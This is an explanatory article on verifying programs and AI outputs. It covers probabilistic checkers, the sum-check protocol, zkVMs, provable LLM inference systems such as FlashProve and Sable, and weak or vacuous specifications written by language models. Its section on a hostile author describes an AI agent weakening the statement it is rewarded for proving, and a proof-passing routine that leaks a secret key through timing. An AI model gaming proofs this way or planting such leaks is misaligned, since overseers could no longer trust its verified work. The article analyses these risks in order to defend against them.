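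The circuits are reversible, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. Each takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each has a chance of 2^−n of giving such an output. The expected number of hits is 2^n, and the chance of none is about:

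```
(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)
```

For n = 10, a random circuit should have about 1,024 hits, and the chance of none is around 10^−445. If a circuit has no hits, there is almost certainly a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has no hits because it turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that a fast checking program V exists, which reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, such that:

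- for every circuit with no hits, some advice makes V accept
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

If V also had to reject every circuit that has a hit, the advice would amount to a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would give every true statement of this kind a short proof. Most complexity theorists think NP and coNP are different. The conjecture is much weaker than that because it allows V to accept some circuits that have a hit. For example, suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. The expected number of different hits among the scrambled bits is one, so about 37 per cent of such circuits have none. V has to accept those, and since nothing else distinguishes them, it will presumably accept the other 63 per cent too.

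Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes proving it among its open problems. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that, purely by luck, have no hits. But Neyman thinks researchers could still find a particular V that seems to work.

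Two later papers extend the conjecture without settling it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under an additional assumption. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version for neural networks but take no position on whether it is true.

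The conjecture, if true, would guarantee that short explanations exist but not that anyone can find them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the most progress with networks whose weights are still random. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates such a network's average output without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it depends on the weights being random, and training gives them structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

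Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that the chance of finding them efficiently is less than 50 per cent. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within six to twelve months.

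## Certificates that a program was run as claimed

A company that runs a large language model can already prove that a particular model produced a particular reply, though nobody can yet prove a useful bound on such a model's accuracy. The certificate is a computational proof, which anyone can check without trusting the company or the computers it used. A check on a single matrix product illustrates the idea most simply.

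### Freivalds' check

Suppose a server multiplies two n × n matrices A and B for a customer and returns a matrix C. Repeating the work by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a much faster check. The customer picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether

```
A(Br) = Cr
```

Since Br is a vector, the customer never multiplies two matrices. The check takes at most about 3n² multiplications, so for n = 10,000 it is over 3,000 times faster than repeating the work.

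If C is correct, the two sides are always equal. If C is wrong, let D = C − AB, and let d be a non-zero entry of D, in row i and column j. Suppose the customer chooses the j-th entry of r last. The other entries have by then contributed a fixed amount s to entry i of Dr, which becomes s if the last choice is 0 and s + d if it is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the check misses the error with probability at most 1/2. The probability that a checker accepts a false claim is called its soundness error. Here it is at most 2^−k after k independent trials, which is less than one in a million for 20 trials.

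In this example, the server gets one entry wrong:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     AB = 19 22     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8          43 50         43 51
```

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

Two of the four vectors reveal the mistake, so the soundness error here is exactly 1/2. Choosing each entry of r from m numbers instead of two lowers the bound on the soundness error to 1/m, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

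The customer must choose r after receiving C. A server that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. The check also needs exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding would make an honest server fail, and any tolerance wide enough to prevent this would also let a dishonest one pass with some wrong results.

### Program checkers

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory. A program checker for a function f receives a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. If P is right on every input, the checker must almost always accept. If P(x) is wrong, the checker must almost always report a bug. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, either result is allowed. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be faster than any program for f, so that it can't compute the answer itself.

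One of their checkers is for programs that decide whether two networks of points and lines are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose P reports that networks G and H are not isomorphic. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G, without revealing which network it picked. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so P's answer fails to match the pick half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the soundness error to less than one in a million.

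A checker tests each output but doesn't prove the program correct, so a correct output today doesn't guarantee a correct one tomorrow. A user who finds an error still doesn't have the right answer. But nobody has to understand the program's code, which is useful if an AI system wrote it and it is too tangled to verify. The check also catches hardware faults, which formal proofs about programs usually assume don't happen.

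Programs can often return extra evidence that makes their results easier to check. When binary search fails to find a key, it could return two neighbouring positions whose values lie on either side of the key. If the array is sorted, a checker can confirm that the key is absent by reading just those two values. CompCert checks its register allocation in a similar way, though Leroy also proved the checker correct.

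### One round of the sum-check protocol

The network checker asks P questions whose answers P can't predict. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff had defined such exchanges in general terms as interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, an honest prover convinces a checker that a true claim is true. If the claim is false, any prover has only a small probability of convincing the checker, even with unlimited computing power, because computing power doesn't help the prover predict the checker's coin tosses.

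The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, is the basis of many modern certificates. The prover claims that a polynomial g, summed over every way of setting its n variables to 0 or 1, gives H. Directly checking this would take 2^n evaluations of g. All arithmetic is in a finite field F, and g has degree at most d in each variable. The first round has four steps:

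1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X) in one variable. An honest prover computes it by leaving the first variable as X and summing g over all settings of the others.
2. The checker confirms that s has degree at most d and that s(0) + s(1) = H.
3. The checker picks a random r from F and sends it to the prover.
4. The prover must now show that g, with its first variable fixed at r, sums to s(r) over the remaining variables.

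Each round removes one variable from the sum, so after n rounds the checker evaluates g once, at the point made up of its random choices.

Suppose g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y, with arithmetic modulo 97. Its values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 10 and the correct first polynomial is s(X) = 4X + 3. A cheater who claims the sum is 12 can't send this polynomial, because s(0) + s(1) is 10. The cheater might send 6X + 3 instead, which passes step 2. The two polynomials are equal only at X = 0, so unless the checker picks r = 0, the cheater has to defend another false claim. If r = 5, the cheater must show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 33, when it is 23. The correct polynomial for the second round is 13Y + 5, and the cheater might send 23Y + 5. If the checker then picks 7, the cheater's polynomial gives 166, or 69 modulo 97, but the checker computes g(5, 7) =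 96 and rejects the claim.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d are equal at no more than d points, so a cheater escapes detection with probability at most d/|F| in any one round and at most nd/|F| over all n rounds. A sum of a billion terms needs 30 rounds, so with d = 3 and a field of about 2^124 elements, the cheater escapes with probability below 2^−117.

Matrix products suit this protocol because each entry of a product is a sum. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai that applies the protocol to language models. The prover starts with a claim about the model's output and reduces it to claims about earlier and earlier layers, until only claims about the input and weights are left.

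### Turning the conversation into a certificate

The last step of the protocol is a problem because g depends on all the data in the computation, including billions of weights that the customer doesn't have. The prover must also hold a separate conversation with every customer. Hash functions solve both problems. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string that looks random, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result.

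To fix the data in advance, the prover hashes it in small pieces, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. The root commits the prover to all the data. To reveal one of a billion pieces later, the prover sends it with the 30 hashes needed to recompute the root. A cheater who altered a single piece would probably escape a few random checks, so the prover encodes the data with a Reed–Solomon code before hashing it. The code treats n numbers as a polynomial of degree below n and lists its values at, say, 2n points. Two different such polynomials have equal values at fewer than n points, so changing one number in the data changes more than half of the list. The checker also has to test that the committed list is close to a valid encoding.

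In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove the conversation between prover and checker. The prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the result in place of the checker's random number. The certificate is then one file that anyone can check at any time.

Suppose the server in Freivalds' check computes its 20 test vectors by hashing A, B and C. It can't choose C to suit the vectors, because changing C changes them, but it can try one wrong C after another until the vectors happen to miss the error. This takes about a million attempts, which is easy if the matrices are small. With 128 vectors it would take around 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. In the interactive version, a cheating server has at most a one-in-a-million chance against 20 vectors, however powerful its computers are, because it gets only one attempt at each set of vectors.

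Cryptographers therefore distinguish proofs, which are sound against any cheater, from arguments, which are sound only against a cheater with bounded computing power. A short certificate based on hashes is an argument. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2^−103 for Sable, treating the hash function as perfectly random. By a standard bound, a cheater who made 2^60 attempts would succeed with probability at most about 2^−43.

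No real hash function is perfectly random, since it is a fixed program that anyone can run. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov exploited this by designing a program that computes the certificate system's own hash function, and produced an accepted certificate for a false output. The attack needs a specially built program, so a customer who receives both the program and the certificate from the same stranger is more at risk than one who chose the program.

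### zkVMs

A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) produces such certificates for ordinary programs. It runs a compiled program, often made of RISC-V instructions, and records each step in a table. Equations between the table's entries express what each instruction should do. To check many equations together, let e1, e2 and so on be the differences between their two sides, and let w1, w2 and so on be random numbers. The sum w1·e1 + w2·e2 + ... is zero if every equation holds, and almost certainly nonzero if any fails. The sum-check protocol can then prove that the sum is zero.

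On a machine with 8-bit numbers, the conditions for adding a and b to get c could be:

```
a + b = c + 256·k
k·(k − 1) = 0                  # k, the carry, is 0 or 1
a, b and c lie between 0 and 255
```

For a = 200 and b = 100, the only solution is c = 44 with k = 1. If the designers forgot the range condition on c, a cheater could also choose c = 300 with k = 0, and the certificate would be valid for an impossible result.

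*SP1 Lean* addresses this risk for SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct. SP1 has a separate group of equations for each kind of operation, such as addition, subtraction or comparison. The project proves in Lean that the equations SP1 actually enforces allow only the correct RISC-V result.

The equations hold in a finite field, so values can wrap round, much like the overflow in Bentley's binary search. Modulo 97, for example, 10 × 10 = 3. Sable works modulo a prime just below 2^31, and Solberg notes that a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2^29. Every equation in Sable therefore comes with proved limits on its terms, so none can wrap round.

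### FlashProve: which model wrote this reply?

A customer who pays for one model can't tell from the text whether another model wrote it. On 2 November 2026 a team from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare published FlashProve, which produces certificates that the text came from the claimed model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of the threat: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the customer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem for auditors, whose evaluation of a model is no longer valid if the company later serves a modified version.

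The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Let W be the commitment, x the text so far, y the next token (a word or piece of a word), and F the function that computes the model's top choice. The basic claim is:

```
the prover knows weights w that match W, and F(w, x) = y
```

FlashProve's certificates are also zero-knowledge, meaning that they reveal nothing about w beyond the truth of the claim.

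The team tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the prover saves work by processing only the active parameters. It also handles many requests together after the replies are finished, and reads the weights from ordinary memory as it needs them, so one 80 GB graphics processor is enough. It proves about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, but only 17 with a single request. A full batch takes nearly four minutes.

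Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that a certificate for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The provider needs 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which lasts for about 16 million requests. It has to expire because each certificate uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights.

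Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as the widely used program vLLM needs to read the same text as a prompt, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. vLLM takes longer per token to write a reply than to read a prompt, so the overhead on a long reply should be lower. It is still far too high for a provider to certify every reply, but a customer could ask for certificates for one randomly chosen reply in a thousand, which would add less than 10 per cent. If the provider had substituted another model in 1 per cent of cases, checking 500 randomly chosen replies would reveal this with a probability of over 99 per cent.

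Earlier systems were much slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds at its best speed. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model, but hasn't published its code.

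ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits Claude with the system's improvements, which came from applying tools from the cryptographic literature in new ways.

### The verifier proved in Lean

FlashProve comes with two certificate verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The team proved three properties of the protocol in Lean: an honest prover can always convince the verifier, a cheater almost never can (soundness), and certificates reveal nothing about the weights. They also proved that the Lean verifier accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier has no such proof, but it agreed with the Lean one on every test certificate. A customer could use the C++ verifier every day and the Lean one for disputes.

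The team admits that the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs may differ. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and the code, and the repository includes an interactive viewer to help. If the Lean definition of the model accidentally left out a layer, the verifier could satisfy its theorem and still certify replies from the wrong model.

Dalal, one of FlashProve's designers, had already encountered this problem. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude formalised thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments for VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to other proof systems. The work exposed an error in one of the zero-knowledge claims, but people still had to check that the Lean statements matched the paper.

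No part of the prover has been formally proved correct. This puts the provider at risk, because a faulty prover could leak the weights that the certificate is supposed to hide. Customers aren't endangered, since a sound verifier rejects false claims however the prover made them. Infobae reports that the time needed to produce a certificate may also reveal something about the weights, a risk Anthropic left for later. The model's architecture isn't secret.

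### An integer copy of the model

FlashProve certifies an integer version of Maverick because a proof system needs exact arithmetic, but providers serve models in floating point. When the team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer version's choices, none matched its top choice at every token, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Solberg reports that the integer version's top choice differs from the 16-bit model's 6.8 per cent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 times.

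FlashProve's main benchmark checks only one token per request. An optional policy checks every token of a reply without measurable slowdown, but accepts tokens that are close to the top choice. This makes it easier for an honest provider to pass, but it can also let through text that another model wrote, if the tokens are close enough to the committed model's top choices. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use, and it accepts a truncated reply as valid. The customer must also get the commitment from a trusted source, because a provider could otherwise commit to a cheaper model and produce valid certificates for it.

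Sable removes some of these limits. Its certificate covers the whole reply, including where the reply stops and any random sampling, if the provider serves Sable's integer version of the model. Sable suits only models whose weights are already public, because it doesn't hide them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 certificates would reveal the weights completely.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
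| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 of 400 billion parameters active | Qwen2.5-32B, all parameters active |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 111 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second |
| Certificate | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
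| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two teams used different GPUs and measured the overhead against different programs, so the speeds and overheads are only roughly comparable. Serving an integer model also loses some accuracy. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top choice as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. The integer versions of two other models, however, scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

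In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to proving an integer copy of the model, because customers don't use that copy. In Song's design, the provider serves the ordinary floating-point model and records its intermediate results. A prover later certifies a random sample of the steps, each to within a bound on its rounding error. If at least half of the computation is wrong, 105 samples all miss the errors with probability at most 2^−105. Even a cheater with 2^64 attempts would have a negligible chance of succeeding.

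With those settings, a provider could still skip just under half of the computation undetected. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 691 samples instead of 105, and the work increases almost in proportion. Song gives a proving time of 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the design has not yet been shown to work at Maverick's scale. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also use sampling, which greatly reduces the work of proving but weakens soundness.

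### Models that prove their answers

A certificate shows only that a particular program produced a particular output, not that the program is the right one or that the output is true. If Maverick outputs 401 as the answer to 17 × 23, FlashProve can certify that output, even though the correct answer is 391.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to prove that its answer is right. They start with a checker V that is sound for the task, so that for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can make V accept except with small probability. A model is self-proving with rate β if, for inputs drawn from a given distribution:

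```
Pr[V accepts the model's answer after questioning the model] ≥ β
```

The rate β is an average over inputs, like the accuracy bounds that Gross and colleagues proved, but V's soundness holds for every input. If the model fails to convince V, the user gets no answer but isn't misled.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model also has to supply two whole numbers u and v, here −1 and 3, such that 84u + 30v = 6. V checks that 6 divides both inputs and that the equation holds. Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides 84u + 30v, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A false answer of 3 would fail, because every value of 84u + 30v is a multiple of 6. The check involves no chance, so it is sound against any cheater.

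Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer on examples of accepted proofs. It nearly always found the right divisor, but V accepted its proof only about 60 per cent of the time. When the examples also included the intermediate steps of Euclid's method for finding u and v, the rate rose to about 96 per cent.

Goldwasser and her coauthor Orr Paradise lectured on the idea at MIT in March 2026, and *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026) is a write-up of one of the lectures. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) presents a second training method, which rewards the model whenever V accepts and so needs fewer worked examples. Developers train language models to write Lean proofs in much the same way, with Lean as the checker. An agent that delivers a program with a Lean proof also fits the definition, if somebody has fixed the specification beforehand. Nobody knows how to write V for most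 of what people ask chatbots to do, such as give advice or summarize a text.

### Combining a proof with a certificate

When a program has a formal proof, a certificate of its run can carry the guarantee to one particular output. Write Pre and Post for the program's precondition and postcondition:

```
formal proof:  for every x with Pre(x), Post(x, P(x)) holds
certificate:   y = P(x) for this particular x
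together:      if Pre(x) holds, then Post(x, y) holds
```

The conclusion can fail only if the certificate is a forgery or something in the trusted base is wrong.

Suppose a licensing office keeps a private, sorted list of revoked licences and publishes a commitment to it. An employer asks about licence 4711, and the office runs a binary search that returns −1. The certificate shows that the program returned −1 when it ran on the committed list. The formal proof shows that, for a sorted list, −1 means the number isn't there. From the two together, the employer learns that licence 4711 isn't on the list, without seeing any of the entries. The employer can't see whether the list is sorted, so the program should check this first and return an error if it isn't.

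The theorem and the certificate must refer to the same program and the same machine. The employer can hash the compiled program in the theorem and compare the result with the hash in the certificate. The zkVM's equations must also agree with the machine model in the formal proof, which is why theorems like those in *SP1 Lean* matter. The assembly code that Claude Code proved for zkSecurity's project is meant for this combination of theorem and certificate. The crash-freedom proofs for the 239 test programs also concern RISC-V instructions, but they assume a model of Linux, so they wouldn't carry over to a zkVM without further work.

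The certificate also rules out wrong answers caused by a faulty processor or by tampering while the program ran, so the employer doesn't need to trust the office's computers or staff to carry out the search. The employer still relies on the office to have put every revoked licence on the list.

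## When the specification is missing, weak or written by the AI

The employer who checks a licence relies on the postcondition of the search routine, and a routine can provably meet a postcondition that is nearly useless. Suppose someone specifies a sorting routine by requiring only that its output is in ascending order:

```
for all positions i < j:  output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

This routine meets the specification for every input:

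```
sort(list):
    return []
```

An empty list is sorted because it has no two elements to compare. The proof is very short, and a proof assistant would accept it.

Besides order, a sorting specification must require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both. If it required only that the two lists have the same length, a list of zeros would pass. If it also required them to contain the same distinct values, the routine could still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2]. For a list of numbers, order and permutation together allow exactly one output.

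*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs both satisfy it but return different outputs for the same valid input. The empty-list routine and a real sorting routine are such a pair, as running both on [2, 1] shows. Some weakness is deliberate. The specification of binary search allows either position if the key occurs twice, and when a mail program sorts messages by date, the order of two simultaneous messages may not matter. A tool can detect that a specification allows different outputs, but a person has to decide whether that is harmless.

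### Vacuous specifications and how to catch them

A specification can be so weak that every program satisfies it, which makes proofs against it valid but vacuous. *VerusEval* (2026) describes two ways this can happen: the precondition is never true, or the postcondition is always true.

A specification can contain an impossible precondition by accident. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the claim but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

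Software can detect many impossible preconditions. One method is to start the routine with an assertion that is always false. If the verifier still reports success, no permitted input reaches the assertion. *KaPilot* (2026), a system in which language models write specifications for Rust code, relies on a similar check in Kani, the verifier that Autoharness uses. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper on specifications that pass only because the situation they describe never arises.

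This check doesn't catch a postcondition that is merely too weak. To find one, a tester can plant bugs in the program, as DeepMind did with Signal's code, and see whether the damaged versions, called mutants, still verify. A typical mutant has a "<" changed to a "≥" or a line deleted. The choice of mutants matters. If the postcondition for a sorting program says only that "the output is in order", a mutant that drops the last element would still verify and so reveal the missing permutation clause, but one that sorts in descending order would fail and wouldn't reveal it.

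A tester can also check a specification against pairs of inputs and outputs, without any program. For the input [2, 1], the sorting specification should accept [1, 2] and reject [], [1, 1] and [2, 1]. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports a mistake that the right test exposes. The task was to pair up numbers so that no pair has a common factor greater than 1. The specification by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex required only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

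All these tests require somebody who knows the right answers, which is why DeepMind had human experts review every specification for Signal. Replacing the experts with another model is risky. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models.

A successful proof can be a sign of a bad specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) considers a model that generates a specification from a written requirement and a program that may contain a bug. Verification of a buggy program should fail if the specification is faithful. If it succeeds, the specification is either too weak to rule out the bug or reproduces the bug from the code.

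### How well models write specifications

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released by late 2025. For each of 164 short programming problems, a model received a description and a correct Python program and had to write a specification in Rocq. The researchers put inputs and outputs from known tests into the specification, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six, had up to three attempts to prove each resulting statement. A specification passed if Gemini proved that it accepted every correct input-output pair (about 756 per problem) and did not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong pairs produced by mutated programs.

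Gemini's own specifications passed for 28 per cent of the problems, GPT-5's for 15 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1's for 1 per cent. These scores probably understate the models' ability, because specifications that experts had written and cross-checked passed for only 30 per cent. A proof attempt may fail because the specification is wrong or because the prover can't find a proof. Gemini had particular trouble proving statements about permutations, so adding the permutation clause that repairs the sorting specification could make the specification more likely to fail this test.

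Together, the six models wrote 107 specifications that passed on all the correct pairs, and Gemini didn't prove that any of these accepted a wrong pair. That is encouraging, but the check was lenient. Gemini attempted a proof only if it first judged that a specification accepted the wrong pair, so a mistaken judgement would have let a weak specification pass.

Other specifications were too strict. One problem asks for the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that required every position where the answer occurs to come no later than any position of a longest string. In the list ["a", "a"], the answer occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0 and no program can satisfy it. This kind of mistake is usually safer than a weak specification because the proof fails and somebody investigates. It becomes dangerous if a caller's proof assumes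 the postcondition before anyone has proved the routine, because 1 ≤ 0 is false and a false assumption can be used to prove anything.

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model works from its own specification, using 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, the model received a short requirement and the function's signature, wrote a specification, and then wrote code to satisfy it. A standard verifier for each language checked the code against the specification. Separately, an automatic procedure checked whether the specification covered a list of obligations that people had written for the problem and hidden from the model.

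Averaged over four models, 71.0 per cent of the programs verified, but only 44.1 per cent verified against a specification that covered the whole requirement. Nearly two in five verified programs therefore came with an incomplete specification. One problem asked for a function that returns x if a flag is true and y otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5's specification covered only the case where the flag is true, so a program that always returned x would have passed. (The automatic procedure gave no credit for specifications it couldn't parse, so the true share of incomplete ones may be somewhat lower.)

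The verification rate alone can give no sign that specifications fail to cover the requirement. On the Rust problems, 91 of the 100 programs by the model Kimi-K2.7-Code verified against its own specifications, and 91 also verified when people supplied the specifications. But of the 91 that verified against the model's own specifications, only 57 had a specification that covered the requirement.

Letting a model repair its code until the verifier accepts it widens the gap between the number of verified programs and the number that also have a complete specification. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, repairs raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. The repairs couldn't change the specification, so they couldn't add anything it had left out.

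Qian and colleagues also had the models list the individual requirements before writing a specification. Coverage rose from 72 to 78 per cent, but fewer programs passed verification, partly because fuller specifications are harder to satisfy. For example, one C routine adds the number at address b to the number at address a. Its first specification required only that the number at a become the sum. When the fuller one also required the number at b to stay the same, the proof failed. The failure revealed a gap in the specification, though Qian and colleagues present it as a loss. If a caller passes the same address twice, the routine changes the number at b, so the specification needs a precondition that the addresses differ, like the one for copying bytes. With both the requirements list and repairs, 49.1 per cent of the programs were verified against a complete specification.

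An AI model may also specify the wrong system. Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Specifications by the leading models in that experiment scored close to 100 per cent for syntax and around 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

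### Twenty-one known bugs, with and without the rule

Most software has no written specification, so anyone looking for bugs has to infer the rules it should follow. A logic bug is a violation of such a rule, and it often causes no crash that a fuzzer could detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measures how much having to infer the rules hinders the search for these bugs.

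The benchmark consists of 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired source code for each bug and had three runs, each with up to 1,000 test inputs. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions. The model had to infer the rule from the code in the blind trials, while the researchers supplied it in the informed trials.

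| Method | Found blind | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 noticed while reading the code |

An informal correctness proof is a prose argument, written without a proof assistant, that the code obeys its rules. A step the model can't justify points to a possible bug. Mythos 5 found all 21 bugs this way when it had the rules but missed 13 when it didn't, so the main difficulty was working out what the code should do.

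The informed result is an upper limit on how much a specification would help in practice. For each bug, the researchers supplied the one rule it violated, which narrowed down where the bug could be. A developer who writes specifications in advance doesn't know which of them the code will violate.

The blind results may also be too high because models remember some of the bugs. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024. But models are also getting better at inferring rules. In blind code review, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the 21 bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

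Informal proofs also found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks small programs before running them in the kernel, and several dozen type-safety issues in the Rust compiler. The rule is unusually clear in both cases because these checkers exist to reject unsafe programs. One of the Rust bugs let safe Rust code access memory that the program had already freed, which proofs like those for SymCrypt rely on the compiler to prevent.

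### An author that may be hostile

These mistakes could all be unintentional, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. People can prevent this by writing the specification themselves and not letting the agent change it. But many programs satisfy the same specification, and the agent still chooses among them.

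The routine below raises g to the power of a secret key modulo n, as in a Diffie–Hellman exchange:

```
power(g, key, n):
    result = 1
    for each bit of key, from left to right:
        result = result * result mod n
        if bit = 1:
            result = result * g mod n
    return result
```

A routine meets its specification by returning g^key mod n for every input. It performs seven multiplications for the key 11 (1011 in binary) and five for the key 8 (1000), so anyone who can time it learns how many ones the key contains. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed how to recover whole keys from many such measurements.

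A hostile author could make the leak much worse. Suppose the routine performs an extra multiplication and discards the result whenever bit number (g mod 256) of the key is 1. The output is still correct every time, and the proof is still valid. But in a key exchange the other party supplies g, so an attacker can choose 256 values of g that each test a different bit and read a 256-bit key from the timings.

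No condition on single runs can exclude every version of the routine that leaks the key through its step count and still accept every safe version. Suppose one safe version always takes seven steps and another always takes five. A third version behaves like the first if the key is odd and like the second if it is even. Every run of the third is also a run of one of the safe versions, so any condition on single runs that accepts both safe versions also accepts the third, even though its step count reveals whether the key is odd. A specification could require exactly seven steps, but it would then reject the safe version that takes five.

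The requirement has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this idea in 1982 under the name non-interference. Write seen(p, s) for everything an attacker can observe when the program runs on public input p and secret s:

```
for every public input p and all secrets s1, s2:
    seen(p, s1) = seen(p, s2)
```

For the property cryptographers call constant time, seen(p, s) is the sequence of instructions the program executes and the memory addresses it uses. The running time may still depend on public inputs, such as the length of the key. The returned value, g^key, isn't part of seen(p, s) because it depends on the key. A separate hardness assumption protects the key from anyone who sees that value.

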